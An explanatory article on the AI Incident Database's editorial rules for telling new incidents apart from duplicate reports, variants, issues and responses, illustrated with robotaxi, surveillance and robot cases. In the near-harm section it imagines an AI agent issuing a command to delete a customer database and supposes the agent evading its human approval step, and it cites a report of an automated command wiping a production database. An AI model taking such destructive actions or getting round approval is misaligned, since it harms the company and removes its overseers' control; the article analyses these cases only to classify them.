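# How the AI Incident Database decides whether a failure is new

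## What the AI Incident Database records and what "new" can mean

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its entries include robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after a faulty facial recognition match, voice-cloning scams and court filings with invented citations. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court document or an official notice. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident already in the archive.

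The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, launched the database publicly in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Sean McGregor, the machine learning safety researcher who started the project, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only these two as current incident editors. It also lists 902 new incidents contributed by Atherton and 93 by the next named person, so much of the archive reflects the searching and judgement of very few people.

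In the database's founding argument, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) observed that aviation and other mature industries collect their failures in databases and use them to improve safety, whereas AI had no such shared record and companies kept making the same mistakes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. Most of the trouble with the word "new" arises because that goal concerns kinds of failure, while the editors record and number particular events.

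The AI Incident Database's editors depend on what becomes public. US law requires airlines to report accidents, but no comparable duty existed for AI when the project began, so the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents" rather than everything the industry knows about. Newer reporting laws may not change this much. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The editors record what public sources allege or establish and do not investigate incidents themselves, which is why so many titles in the archive contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

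### From a source to a numbered record

On 9 November 2026, the first day of the service, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city issued a notice suspending the buses until it had investigated, and that notice is now attached to Incident 1825 on the AI Incident Database site.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; Version 2, dated 1 October 2026) sets the current rules for getting from such a notice to such a number. It splits the work into two passes. On the first, the editor enters the source as a report, which is a document kept as evidence, with its own title, author, publication date, web address and full text. The editor removes advertisements and menus but doesn't change the wording. A report on the Toyooka crash keeps the city's own title,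 even though it is about the suspension of a bus trial and hardly mentions a crash.

Before going further, the editor searches the archive for the same event, trying system names, places, alternate spellings and distinctive phrases. If the event is already there, the new report is added to the existing record. If it is not there but qualifies, the editor leaves the form's incident number field blank, which allows the database to create a new record.

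The editor writes that record on the second pass. An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An incident ID is a numbered entry in which editors mark out and summarise one such event or one traceable episode. The summary has a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The date should be the day of the harm where the sources support one, so the bus incident would be dated 9 November regardless of when the editor found the notice.

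A near harm is a chain of events that could easily have caused harm if something outside the AI system had not stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, the event would usually not qualify, because a built-in safeguard would have stopped it.

The Toyooka notice also documents a response, a concrete action someone takes because of an incident. Suspending the service is a response, and a later recall, fine or official finding would be too. Editors attach responses to the record of the original event.

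Editors file a submission as an issue, rather than an incident, when it warns of a harm or near harm from an AI system that has not yet happened or has not yet been noticed. A typical example is a laboratory demonstration that a model is vulnerable to some attack. Editors file a submission as a variant when it describes a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Material that is not an incident, issue or variant is outside the database's scope.

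### What makes an AI system "implicated"

In the AIID, an "AI system" is the whole arrangement in which capabilities such as perception, prediction or language generation play a meaningful part. It can include sensors, fixed rules, mechanical parts, human operators and office routines. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an early article in the machine learning newsletter The Batch, noted that the database counted the flight control system involved in the two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, even though that system was deterministic software with no machine learning.

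Because the definition is so wide, what it excludes depends largely on the word "implicated". Atherton and McGregor offer a practical test, similar to the but-for test in law. A system is not implicated if the specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

The bus easily passes the test because it detected an oncoming vehicle, steered left and hit the wall, and this collision would probably not have happened without that manoeuvre. The city had not yet established a cause when it published the notice, but the test does not require an established cause. A system can be implicated without being the sole or main cause, and the label does not imply a proven defect or legal fault. The test excludes cases where AI is present but does not contribute to the harm. For example, if a company collects employee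 data for an AI project and leaks it through an ordinary error in access controls, the leak would have happened in the same way whatever the data was for.

### New source, new event, new failure mode

An invented case shows how three different things can be new. Suppose a driverless car called the Heron hits a parked fire engine one night in March because the flashing lights keep its cameras from detecting the fire engine. A local newspaper covers the crash, and the database's editors create an incident ID for it.

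Two days later a second newspaper runs its own story, which includes an interview with one of the firefighters. The source is new and may add useful facts, so the editors should store the story as another report. But it covers the same crash, so the incident keeps its number.

In June another Heron hits another fire engine in a different city, again because of the lights. The event is new, with different people in danger and perhaps different consequences. But the car failed in the same way as in March, so this crash could be classed as a variant of the March incident.

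In September a car from a rival maker, the Plover, drives into an ambulance, and investigators find that flashing lights had blinded its cameras too. The editors cannot treat this as a variant, because the system is different. They would normally create a new incident ID, perhaps with a link to the Heron's. Yet the failure mode, the way this kind of system goes wrong, has been on record since March. An engineer at a third company would learn mainly that the weakness is not limited to one maker, since the mechanism was already known.

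A new failure mode would be a Heron braking hard on a motorway because it mistakes a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. If a lorry then ran into the back of it, both the event and the failure mode would be new, and the editors would create a number just as they did for the Plover. Someone looking only at the numbers could not tell the two cases apart. If a researcher had instead found the billboard problem on a test track, with nobody in danger, the failure mode could be new without any incident, and it would enter the archive as an issue.

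The AI Incident Database assigns incident numbers to events and numbers reports in a separate series, and neither series numbers failure modes. For example, Report 7027, an engineer's account of how an automated command wiped out his company's production database, belongs to Incident 1424. The report series also includes issues. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) mentions issue report 2962, on a security firm's tests of an AI password cracker.

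The editors know that one failure can appear under several incident numbers. Kate Perkins, then an editor, said in the same piece that she often cites Incidents 6 and 106, about Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda. She said both show the harm of training a chatbot on data that contains inappropriate language, and she hoped not to see a third such incident.

### How large the archive is

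The Batch reported that the database held 1,174 articles on 77 incidents in its early days. By late 2022 it had more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The 500th incident came in the spring of 2023, and in 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Over this period, the average number of reports per incident fell from about fifteen to about four.

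Later figures are patchier. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses a full copy of the database downloaded on 13 January 2025, which contained 874 incidents. By November 2025 the total had passed 1,200, according to the Virginia Commonwealth University blog post *The AI Incident Database* (2025). McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) gives a total of over 5,000 reports in January 2026. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures of 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

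In mid-November 2026 the newest record on the AI Incident Database home page was Incident 1828. The database probably held somewhat fewer than 1,828 live records, because when editors find that two records describe the same event, they can retire one and redirect its number to the other. For an exact figure, a researcher has to count the incidents in a snapshot, a dated export of the whole database that stays fixed while the live site changes. Allmendinger and colleagues used AIID data from 1 September 2026, but their figure of 2,872 incidents since 2016 combines it with data from a second archive, the AIAAIC Repository.

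The rate at which new IDs are added is also a poor guide to the rate of harm. Atherton listed 109 new IDs for February to April 2026 in one *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and 148 for May to July in the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Another 210 followed in about three and a half months, up to Incident 1828. Some of that may well reflect more harm, or more reporting of it, but Atherton explains that many IDs come from going back through older coverage. For instance, reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led him to search older local press coverage. The resulting cluster of Kosovo incidents was new to the database, though some of the events were many months old.

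### How the rules developed

For the first collection, Sam Yoon, a research assistant, started from links that two researchers had gathered, ran Google searches on key words they suggested, and read the promising results on the first three pages. He left out hypothetical or academic material and anything that involved no real harm. Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contributed to the first written criteria. There was no agreed definition of AI, so the project developed its criteria as it collected cases, an approach that the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls "adaptive". The site still tells people to submit something even if they are unsure whether it qualifies.

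By 2022 the review queue had filled with reports that described a danger but no event, and McGregor and colleagues proposed adding two categories, issues and variants, alongside the original category of incident. Editors were using a public guide by May 2023, but Khoa Lam, then senior editor, told Atherton and colleagues that his biggest challenge was still deciding whether something was an incident.

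Version 2 keeps the old distinctions and adds guidance on applying them, including the two-pass procedure, a fuller account of how campaigns relate to the single events within them, and cautions for researchers. Atherton and McGregor call the rules defaults, which editors may set aside when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Editors should leave a brief note when such an exception affects where one incident ends and another begins. The new version applies to new records and those under active revision. Older entries can stay as they are until someone has a reason to reopen them, so editors may have used different rules to set the boundaries of two records that appear side by side in a search.

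## Reports and incident IDs: when a new source describes an old event

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) counted 3,805 reports on 815 incidents in an October 2024 copy of the database. Only one report per incident can be the first, so editors attached nearly four in five reports to an incident the database already covered.

### The order of the decisions

Atherton and McGregor set out five steps for an editor with a new source:

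1. Search the incident summaries, likely synonyms and the relevant entity pages, which list the incidents linked to a particular company, person, group or product.
2. If the source mainly adds information about an event already on record, attach it to that incident.
3. If it describes a distinct event with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms, consider a variant.
4. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, create a new incident, with a link to related ones where that is useful.
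5. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an issue or leave it out.

The order of the steps matters because the categories overlap. A second article about the Heron's crash in March describes the same car, cause and damage as the first. An editor who began by comparing systems, causes and harms could easily mistake it for a variant and record a second crash that never happened. Editors also have to check for variants before creating a new incident, because every repeat crash is a new event in the ordinary sense and would otherwise get its own number without anyone comparing it with the earlier ones.

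Leaving issues until the end helps with sources that are hard to classify alone. A city's announcement of a hearing on robotaxis may not describe any crash or obstruction, so it seems to express general concern. An editor who has already found the obstruction that led to the hearing will know where the announcement belongs.

Atherton and McGregor provide a shorter workflow for ordinary submissions, with the steps in a different order. The editor first checks that there is a specific event, that an AI system is implicated and that there is harm or near harm, then looks for an existing record. If the editor can't tell whether the event is already on record, they should keep the report and ask for editorial review rather than guess.

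This short version has no branch for variants. Doubt about whether an event is a variant is one of the listed reasons to stop and consult the full guide, but an editor who doesn't notice the resemblance to an earlier incident will see a new, qualifying event and give it a new incident ID. The editor has another chance to catch the mistake when completing the publication checklist, which includes confirming that any variant and related-incident decisions are correct.

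### Later articles, lawsuits and recalls

The second step is based on what Atherton and McGregor call the many-to-one rule, which means that many reports can belong to one incident. Coverage by a second outlet, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not by itself justify another incident ID. The same is true of a recall, sanction or apology that is a later stage of the original event, and of a source that adds victims or corrects figures. Without this rule, a crash that led to three lawsuits and a fine could appear in the archive as five incidents.

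One example is a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local news report describes the obstruction, and a regulator later publishes a notice that it is investigating. The notice describes a new action, but the regulator is investigating the same obstruction, so the editor attaches the notice to the existing incident, either as a response or as an additional report.

On 1 March 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo on its way to a passenger blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting. Both the company and emergency medical officials confirmed this, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A city council member then called on Waymo to meet officials, but Waymo declined to attend a public safety meeting, which went ahead without it. The AI Incident Database groups four reports covering these events under *Incident 1543* (2026), which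 has a single date, the day of the shooting.

The fourth report is harder to classify because officials said at the meeting that as many as five Waymos had blocked first responders during the shooting. These could count as five events, with different cars and perhaps different streets. The editors treated the story as more information about the event they already had, which seems reasonable, since all the cars blocked the same emergency response. But the title and description still mention only one robotaxi, so someone who reads only those will not learn about the others. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to change a description only when new information alters the essential event, harm or mechanism, and four more cars arguably do alter the event.

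The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the same episode differently in its monitor, which automatically collects and classifies news about AI. *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) combines the blocked ambulance with a separate event in which someone shot at another Waymo. Eight weeks later, the monitor added *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), apparently a second record of the same obstruction, based on coverage of the safety meeting.

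Classifying a later document as a response rather than another report changes its label but not its incident number. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* used a narrower definition, limiting responses to official public statements from organisations allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. One example is the account Knightscope published after its security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping centre in 2016. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) presented the database's new form for such statements as a way for the organisations involved to report on themselves. Atherton and McGregor now also count actions by regulators, courts, insurers and harmed parties. Under the older definition, the regulator's notice about the robotaxi could only have been another report.

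Recall notices need closer reading, because a notice may also be the first public evidence of some events. Suppose the Heron's maker recalls its software, and the notice lists the March crash along with two collisions in private car parks that no newspaper covered. The recall is a response to the March crash. The two collisions are not in the archive, so the editor has to take each through the five steps, using the notice as the source. If the notice had described only the defect and the March crash, there would be nothing new to record.

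Atherton and McGregor state this exception only for recalls, but their wording would also allow it for lawsuits. They write that a lawsuit does not "by itself" create a new incident, and a complaint could easily describe an event that the press had never reported.

### Searching for an existing record

All of this depends on the editor finding the existing record. The database held 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), too many for anyone to remember. Atherton and McGregor describe the numbered incident list as the fastest check. Editors should also search for names, places and phrases, and check likely entity pages and the names of court cases. Editors who use AI tools for research, in particular, should not assume an event is absent until they have tried all of these and, where one is available, a database export.

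Since 2022 the submission form has suggested existing incidents that may match the text someone enters. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes the tool that does this, which began as a student project. A neural network turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The tool compares this vector with the average vector of each incident's reports and returns the closest matches. When the students tested it on reports they had held out, it matched about 94% of them to the correct incident. It was less reliable on texts of only a few sentences, and the students suspected that it was biased against incidents with few reports.

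The site's lists of similar incidents give some reason to share that suspicion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 563* concerns two Cruise robotaxis and an ambulance in San Francisco, but none of the three incidents in its list involves an ambulance. They are a fatal Uber crash (25 reports), a bus accident in Las Vegas (23) and a collision between a Waymo and a bus (27). *Incident 112* is about ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. Its list has three other policing cases but none of the other ShotSpotter incidents in the archive. Two lists are not much evidence, but an editor who trusted the ShotSpotter list would have missed the most obvious matches.

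Newer models seem much better at matching reports to existing incidents. Russo and colleagues trained one on most of their 3,805 reports and tested it on the rest. It put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time when given titles and full descriptions, and 77.2% of the time when given only titles. A standard keyword method scored 58.4%.

Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so these figures measure how well the model finds an existing record, not how well it would recognise a new event. The model ranks existing incidents, so it will produce a top three even for an event that has no record. The test may also have been easier than an editor's real task. The model compared reports with incident titles and descriptions, and editors may have written some of those from the same reports. In practice, the description is written before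 the new report arrives, and that report may use quite different words. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity can miss causes and system details that a report doesn't state, and they had not yet tried the model in the editors' workflow.

### How a duplicate gets through

The company that makes ShotSpotter was also called ShotSpotter until it changed its name to SoundThinking. Editors had entered the old name as the developer in Incident 112, which covers police departments' complaints that the system was unreliable. A later report that the system was only 47% accurate in Chicago became Incident 637, with SoundThinking as the developer. The AI Incident Database's *ShotSpotter* page lists four incidents under the old company name, but not Incident 637. An editor who checked only the new name would probably have found no earlier incidents.

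The dates would not have helped either, because Incident 112 is dated October 2012, while the AI Incident Database's *Chicago residents* page dates the accuracy finding to 31 January 2024. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to search for former names before creating an entity, and to treat those names as aliases of one company.

The editors later caught the duplicate. The AI Incident Database's *Citation record for Incident 637* now contains only a notice that the incident duplicates Incident 112, that its reports have moved there, and that new reports and citations should go there too. Anyone who follows an old citation can still find the evidence. However, the ShotSpotter page still shows Incident 637, with its one report, in a section on related entities.

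The surviving record does not always have the lower number. The AI Incident Database's *Citation record for Incident 542* points readers back to *Incident 123*, on errors in a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis. But the database's *Citation record for Incident 88* points them forward to Incident 1057, which the notice's standard wording still calls the "previously existing" incident. The event was not new to the archive when it was given the number 1057, because it already had an entry as Incident 88.

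Incident 637 counted as a duplicate only because the editors had defined Incident 112 as one long episode of complaints about the system. Incident 112 has fifteen reports from 2012 to 2024, beginning with the decision by Troy, New York, to switch the system off and ending with an audit of the New York City police's use of it. In everyday speech, Troy's decision and an accuracy figure for Chicago twelve years later are not the same event. If the editors had made a separate record for each city, Incident 637 might well have remained a separate incident.

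### When the sources disagree

Atherton and McGregor do not define "the same underlying event", and usually they don't need to. Russo and colleagues reproduce two reports on an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. In one, an automated machine punctures a can of bear repellent and 54 workers need treatment. According to the headline of the other, a robot was to blame and 24 workers went to hospital. The figures may be counts of different things, and it is very unlikely that two Amazon warehouses in New Jersey both had a bear repellent accident on a Wednesday. The editors assigned both reports to a single incident.

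The San Francisco ambulance case is harder, because the sources disagree about what the AI system did. On 14 August 2023, two Cruise robotaxis stopped on a street where an ambulance crew was treating a badly injured man, who later died. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) gives the Fire Department's account that a car had struck the man and the robotaxis delayed his transport. Cruise denied causing a delay. Its footage appeared to show that one robotaxi had left before the crew loaded the patient and that other vehicles could pass the second. Weeks later, Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* (2023) reported that a city bus had hit the man and that the fire chief did not attribute his death to Cruise.

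The sources differ on what struck the victim, whether the robotaxis held up the ambulance and whether any delay mattered. But they clearly describe the same ambulance on the same day, and they draw on the same internal Fire Department report. The editors attached both articles to a single incident, number 563. This suggests we can read the phrase to mean that two sources describe the same underlying event if they are accounts of one occurrence, even if one gets important facts wrong.

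This reading helps less when the disputed facts are the ones that identify the occurrence. Suppose a third article said that a Waymo blocked an ambulance carrying a bus victim in San Francisco on 15 August. The reporter might have got the company and the date wrong, or there might have been a second obstruction. A second obstruction is plausible because the Fire Department told The New York Times that it knew of more than 70 cases of autonomous vehicles interfering with emergency responders. When such events are that common, a matching city and a similar story are weak evidence that the articles describe the same event. The editor would want the patient's name, a dispatch record or video, though much less evidence would be enough in the bear repellent case.

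If the editor still cannot tell whether the source describes a new event, they should follow the instruction for unclear cases and ask for review. That seems wise because wrongly merging two events is harder to notice later than wrongly splitting one. Someone may spot the resemblance between two records of the same event and redirect one ID to the other. When two events are merged, the second has no record of its own, and the differences between the sources can pass for ordinary reporting errors.

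### When later reporting undermines a record

A staging copy of the AI Incident Database shows what looks like an earlier title for Incident 563, which states without qualification that a stalled Cruise robotaxi blocked the ambulance of a patient who later died. According to the current title, Cruise was "initially blamed" and later reports cleared it. The editor's note explains the reversal and adds that the record remains to document the changing understanding of such vehicles' role.

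The correction may slightly overstate what city officials said. According to the editor's note, they stated that the delay did not contribute to the death. But in the joint statement that Gizmodo quotes, the fire chief and the city's transport agency say only that the chief "has not attributed" the death to Cruise, which is weaker than finding that the cars made no difference.

When later reporting undermines a core premise of a record, for example by revealing that someone forged a forensic report, Atherton and McGregor's rule is that editors should pause work on the material or revise the record to show the uncertainty. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

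Incident 563 probably doesn't reach that point. The new reporting weakened the link between the robotaxis and the death, but nobody disputed that the robotaxis were there, and the Fire Department's complaint about a delay was contested but not withdrawn. Atherton and McGregor normally count interference with an emergency response as an incident, so the record can stand without the death. A record would reach that point if editors had logged a damaging video of a politician as a deepfake and the footage turned out to be genuine. The politician might have suffered just as much, but no AI system would be implicated.

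### Exceptions and editor's notes

The rules are defaults, so an editor can sometimes reach a different result from the one the five steps suggest. Atherton and McGregor want such departures to be narrow. They ask for a brief note when a departure affects an incident's boundary, its date, the attribution of responsibility, the naming of a harmed person or the merging of two entities. In one of their templates, an editor who has created a new incident rather than a variant must name the earlier incident and the feature that differs. They also warn editors not to change an incident's boundary silently when correcting an error.

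In practice, the notes may be less complete than this. The same guide tells editors to use the notes field sparingly and not to treat notes as mandatory, which is in tension with the request to record departures. The note on the Austin ambulance gives the date of the event and the date in June when the ID was created, but no reason for keeping up to five obstructing cars in one record. If a record has no note about its boundary, the editor may have applied the default, made an exception without recording it, or not noticed there was a choice.

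## Issues: failures recorded before any harmful event

Until late 2022, the AIID's editors could only accept a submission as an incident or reject it. They had a backlog of reports that described no event, and rejecting these would have lost useful warnings. McGregor and colleagues proposed a category called "issue" for such reports, defined as an alleged harm by an AI system that has "yet to occur or be detected". The current definition adds near harms but otherwise keeps their wording.

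In the blog post that followed the paper, McGregor and colleagues described their definition of an incident as "eventy" and listed three news stories that did not meet it. One reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges with 97% accuracy. McGregor and colleagues thought harm was inevitable, but it had not happened. Another warned that deepfakes created new risks for people in online relationships, without giving a specific example. The third covered research in which small changes to street signs, such as writing on a stop sign, fooled machine learning algorithms, but nobody had exploited this weakness.

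McGregor and colleagues borrowed the distinction between issues and incidents from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a known flaw in web server software. An exposure, as they use the word, is an event, such as a server with that flaw leaking private data. People who run servers should not need to see a leak before fixing the flaw, and McGregor and colleagues wanted issues to give companies that deploy AI the same kind of notice.

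The lower tier was also designed with future reporting laws in mind. In US aviation, operators must always report accidents, but they can choose whether to report less serious incidents unless an authority demands it. If governments start to punish companies for hiding AI incidents, a lower tier would let a company disclose a problem first and settle later whether it counts as an incident.

According to the blog post, the choice between incident and issue usually depends on whether someone alleges that the stricter criteria are met. The second story would have been an incident if even one person had credibly said that a deepfake had deceived her.

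### The checkpoint reports

The paper's main example is a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. McGregor and colleagues had not accepted them as an incident because they knew of no Palestinian the software had misidentified. The new category would at least keep the reports in the database. If McGregor and colleagues learned of a misidentification, they would create an incident and attach the reports to it, and later misidentifications by the same system would be variants.

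They acknowledged another view, that even a system that never made a mistake would be harmful, because its existence could already affect Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. On this view, the editors did not need to wait for an error. Amnesty International later took a similar position when it described Red Wolf, a military system at checkpoints in Hebron, and argued that facial recognition for surveillance is incompatible with human rights.

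McGregor and colleagues saw a problem with causation in this framing. Soldiers would still run the checkpoints without the software, and Palestinians might themselves argue that removing it would not remove the harm. The case could then fail the but-for test.

This objection seems right about only some of the harm. Israel controlled Palestinians' movement at checkpoints before it had facial recognition, and some labourers told NPR that the new gates had spared them a two-hour wait (*Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*, 2019). But the privacy complaint is about the state's ability to recognise and track people by their faces. Israeli officials told NPR that they held photos of about 450,000 Palestinians in a biometric database, and soldiers could hardly match that many faces by eye. So an editor's answer to the but-for question depends on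 which harm the editor is considering.

The editors seem to have accepted the privacy framing in at least one record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 368* has ten reports on Blue Wolf, a phone app that Israeli soldiers used to identify Palestinians in the West Bank. The incident's description is about monitoring and doesn't mention a misidentification. One of the ten reports is the NPR article on checkpoints, which mentions misidentification only as a general worry about the technology. It is unclear whether the ten include the nine that the editors had held back. A chart in the blog post shows just over 400 incidents in December 2022, so the editors had probably assigned the number 368 by then, within weeks of the paper.

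Blue Wolf may have been easier to accept because the sources described specific acts by soldiers. According to the OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022), soldiers had to upload photos and personal data for at least 50 Palestinians per shift. An editor could therefore record a series of acts as well as the system's existence.

Reports of misidentification eventually came from Gaza rather than the West Bank. The OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024) describes soldiers detaining civilians whom facial recognition had wrongly flagged as militants. The Gaza programme used technology from Corsight AI and Google Photos, whereas AnyVision had supplied the West Bank checkpoints. The AI Incident Database records the Gaza case separately, as Incident 659.

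An editor would probably have less trouble with the original nine reports today, because Atherton and McGregor count interference with civil liberties as a harm and list privacy among the interests an incident can damage. For surveillance claims, they still want editors to check that the source describes a bounded deployment with traceable decisions.

### The five-question test

Atherton and McGregor break the definition of an incident into five questions:

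1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Is there harm or credible near harm that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the essential facts?

An event counts as an incident only if the answer to all five questions is yes. The deepfake story from 2022 fails the first question, and the stop sign research fails the fourth because the researchers fooled an algorithm without endangering anyone. Both can still be issues. A no to the third question is usually more serious, because the editors learn little about AI from an event that AI did not help to cause. For example, an ordinary data leak from an AI project is outside the database's scope altogether.

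The threshold for harm is fairly low. A court filing that a lawyer later corrected, an unjustified account suspension, or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify.

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should presume is not an incident. Some of it is unsurprising, such as forecasts, thought experiments, general criticism of a product and statistics that nobody can trace to particular events. The other exclusions are closer to the line, and a change in circumstances can turn each into an incident:

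| Presumed not to be an incident | What would make it one |
|---|---|
| A model fails a benchmark or makes an error in testing | Someone relies on a similar error and suffers for it |
| A researcher demonstrates an attack as a proof of concept | An attacker uses it against a real target |
| A lawyer catches an invented citation in a private draft | The citation reaches a court in a filing |
| Thousands of people cannot reach a chatbot during an outage | The outage interrupts emergency care |

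The same technical failure can lead to an issue or an incident. When a chatbot invents a citation, the result is normally a product error or an issue if the lawyer checks the draft, and an incident if she doesn't. A small number of incidents involving a given failure may therefore mean that the failure is rare, or that people usually catch it.

These are presumptions, so an editor can still accept a source on the list if it documents an event that passes the causation and harm tests. Scale alone does not make an event an incident, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating an outage as one just because many people reported it.

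### Near harm and the two robots

An event that causes no harm can still qualify as a near harm, such as when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because Atherton and McGregor require that something independent of the system prevented the harm.

They don't explain why they treat the two robots differently. One possible reason is that a safeguard that worked once will probably work again, while there may be nobody near the switch next time.

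The external factor can also be a person whose job is to prevent harm. In another example, a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. This is a near harm even if the employee followed the bank's fraud procedure exactly, because that procedure is not part of the scammer's system. An attempted hack can likewise be a near harm if a real target was in danger and the attack failed for some independent reason, but a routine blocked probe does not qualify.

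Reports of real cases often omit the detail needed to classify them. In 2025 a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, began moving violently during a test in China and knocked over the computer that controlled it. According to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), only a complete power shutdown brought it under control. If an engineer cut the power, the case closely matches the first robot. If an automatic cut-off did, it looks more like the second, although damage to the computer could count as actual harm.

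### An AI agent and its human approver

The robot examples are harder to apply when the safeguard is a person. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent issues a command to delete the customer database. The product shows every destructive command to an engineer for approval, and she reads this one and rejects it.

Atherton and McGregor do not discuss such a case. Their definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows, which suggests that the engineer is part of the system. If so, her refusal is a built-in safeguard working as designed, which usually means the event is not a near harm.

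But people who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them, so her refusal may owe more to luck than an automatic shutdown does. If near harms matter because the next time might go worse, this one seems to matter. The worker who cut the robot's power may also have been an operator, and perhaps used an emergency stop button that the manufacturer had installed.

Driver assistance is a useful comparison because a human driver is supposed to supervise the car. Atherton and McGregor treat an unsafe manoeuvre as ordinarily incident-level and make no exception for one that the driver corrects. But by the time the driver intervenes, the car has already done something dangerous on a road, whereas the agent has only proposed a deletion. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the consequential authority an agent exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages, and this agent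 had not exercised any.

So the refusal probably does not make this a near harm, though the word "usually" leaves an editor some room. The answer would be different if something outside the approval process had prevented the harm. For example, the engineer might have approved the command out of habit, and a colleague might have happened to notice and cut the connection in time. Or the agent might have found a way around the approval step, and the deletion might have failed only because the database was offline for maintenance.

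Even if a company saw its agent propose the same disastrous command every week, none of those proposals would create an incident ID. The pattern could enter the database as an issue, but only if someone made it public.

### Harm that nobody has detected

The phrase "yet to occur or be detected" covers two different situations. When the editors filed the stop sign research as an issue, they had no reason to think that an altered sign had already caused a crash. In the case of the deepfake story, scammers may well have already deceived people in online relationships, but the article didn't identify a victim.

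The checkpoint reports probably also belonged with the undetected harms. NPR reported that nearly 100,000 Palestinian labourers crossed the checkpoints each day and that AnyVision advertised a 99.9% identification rate. If the software checked all of them and failed 0.1% of the time, it would fail about 100 times a day. Many of those failures might only have kept a gate shut until a soldier looked at someone's card. Still, it is hard to believe that the system had never misidentified anyone in a way that mattered, even though the editors had no report of it.

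Some harms are difficult to detect even with good access. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a harm is intangible, such as one that depends on social norms, an analyst may be unable to tell whether it definitely occurred or only could have. Database editors have classified harms in part of the database using a framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so that researchers can track actual harms and still study potential ones. If a harm occurred but went undetected, an analyst working from public sources can only record it as a possibility.

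An incident can have an earlier date than the issue that warned of it. Suppose a newspaper warns in 2027 that a hospital's triage software might miss stroke patients, and the editors file the article as an issue. In 2029 an audit finds that the software missed one in 2025. Editors date an incident by the event where they can, so the new incident would be dated 2025, two years before the warning, although nobody outside the hospital could have known of it until 2029.

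### The OECD's "hazard"

The OECD has a similar pair of categories, incidents and hazards. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) speak of an AI incident when an AI system has, directly or indirectly, injured people's health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated legal rights, or damaged property, the environment or a community. An AI hazard is a situation or occurrence that could plausibly cause harm of this kind. They classify near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID's editors classify near harms as incidents.

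| Event | AIID | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power just in time | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard, as a near miss |
| A laboratory shows that the robot can lose control | Issue | Hazard |

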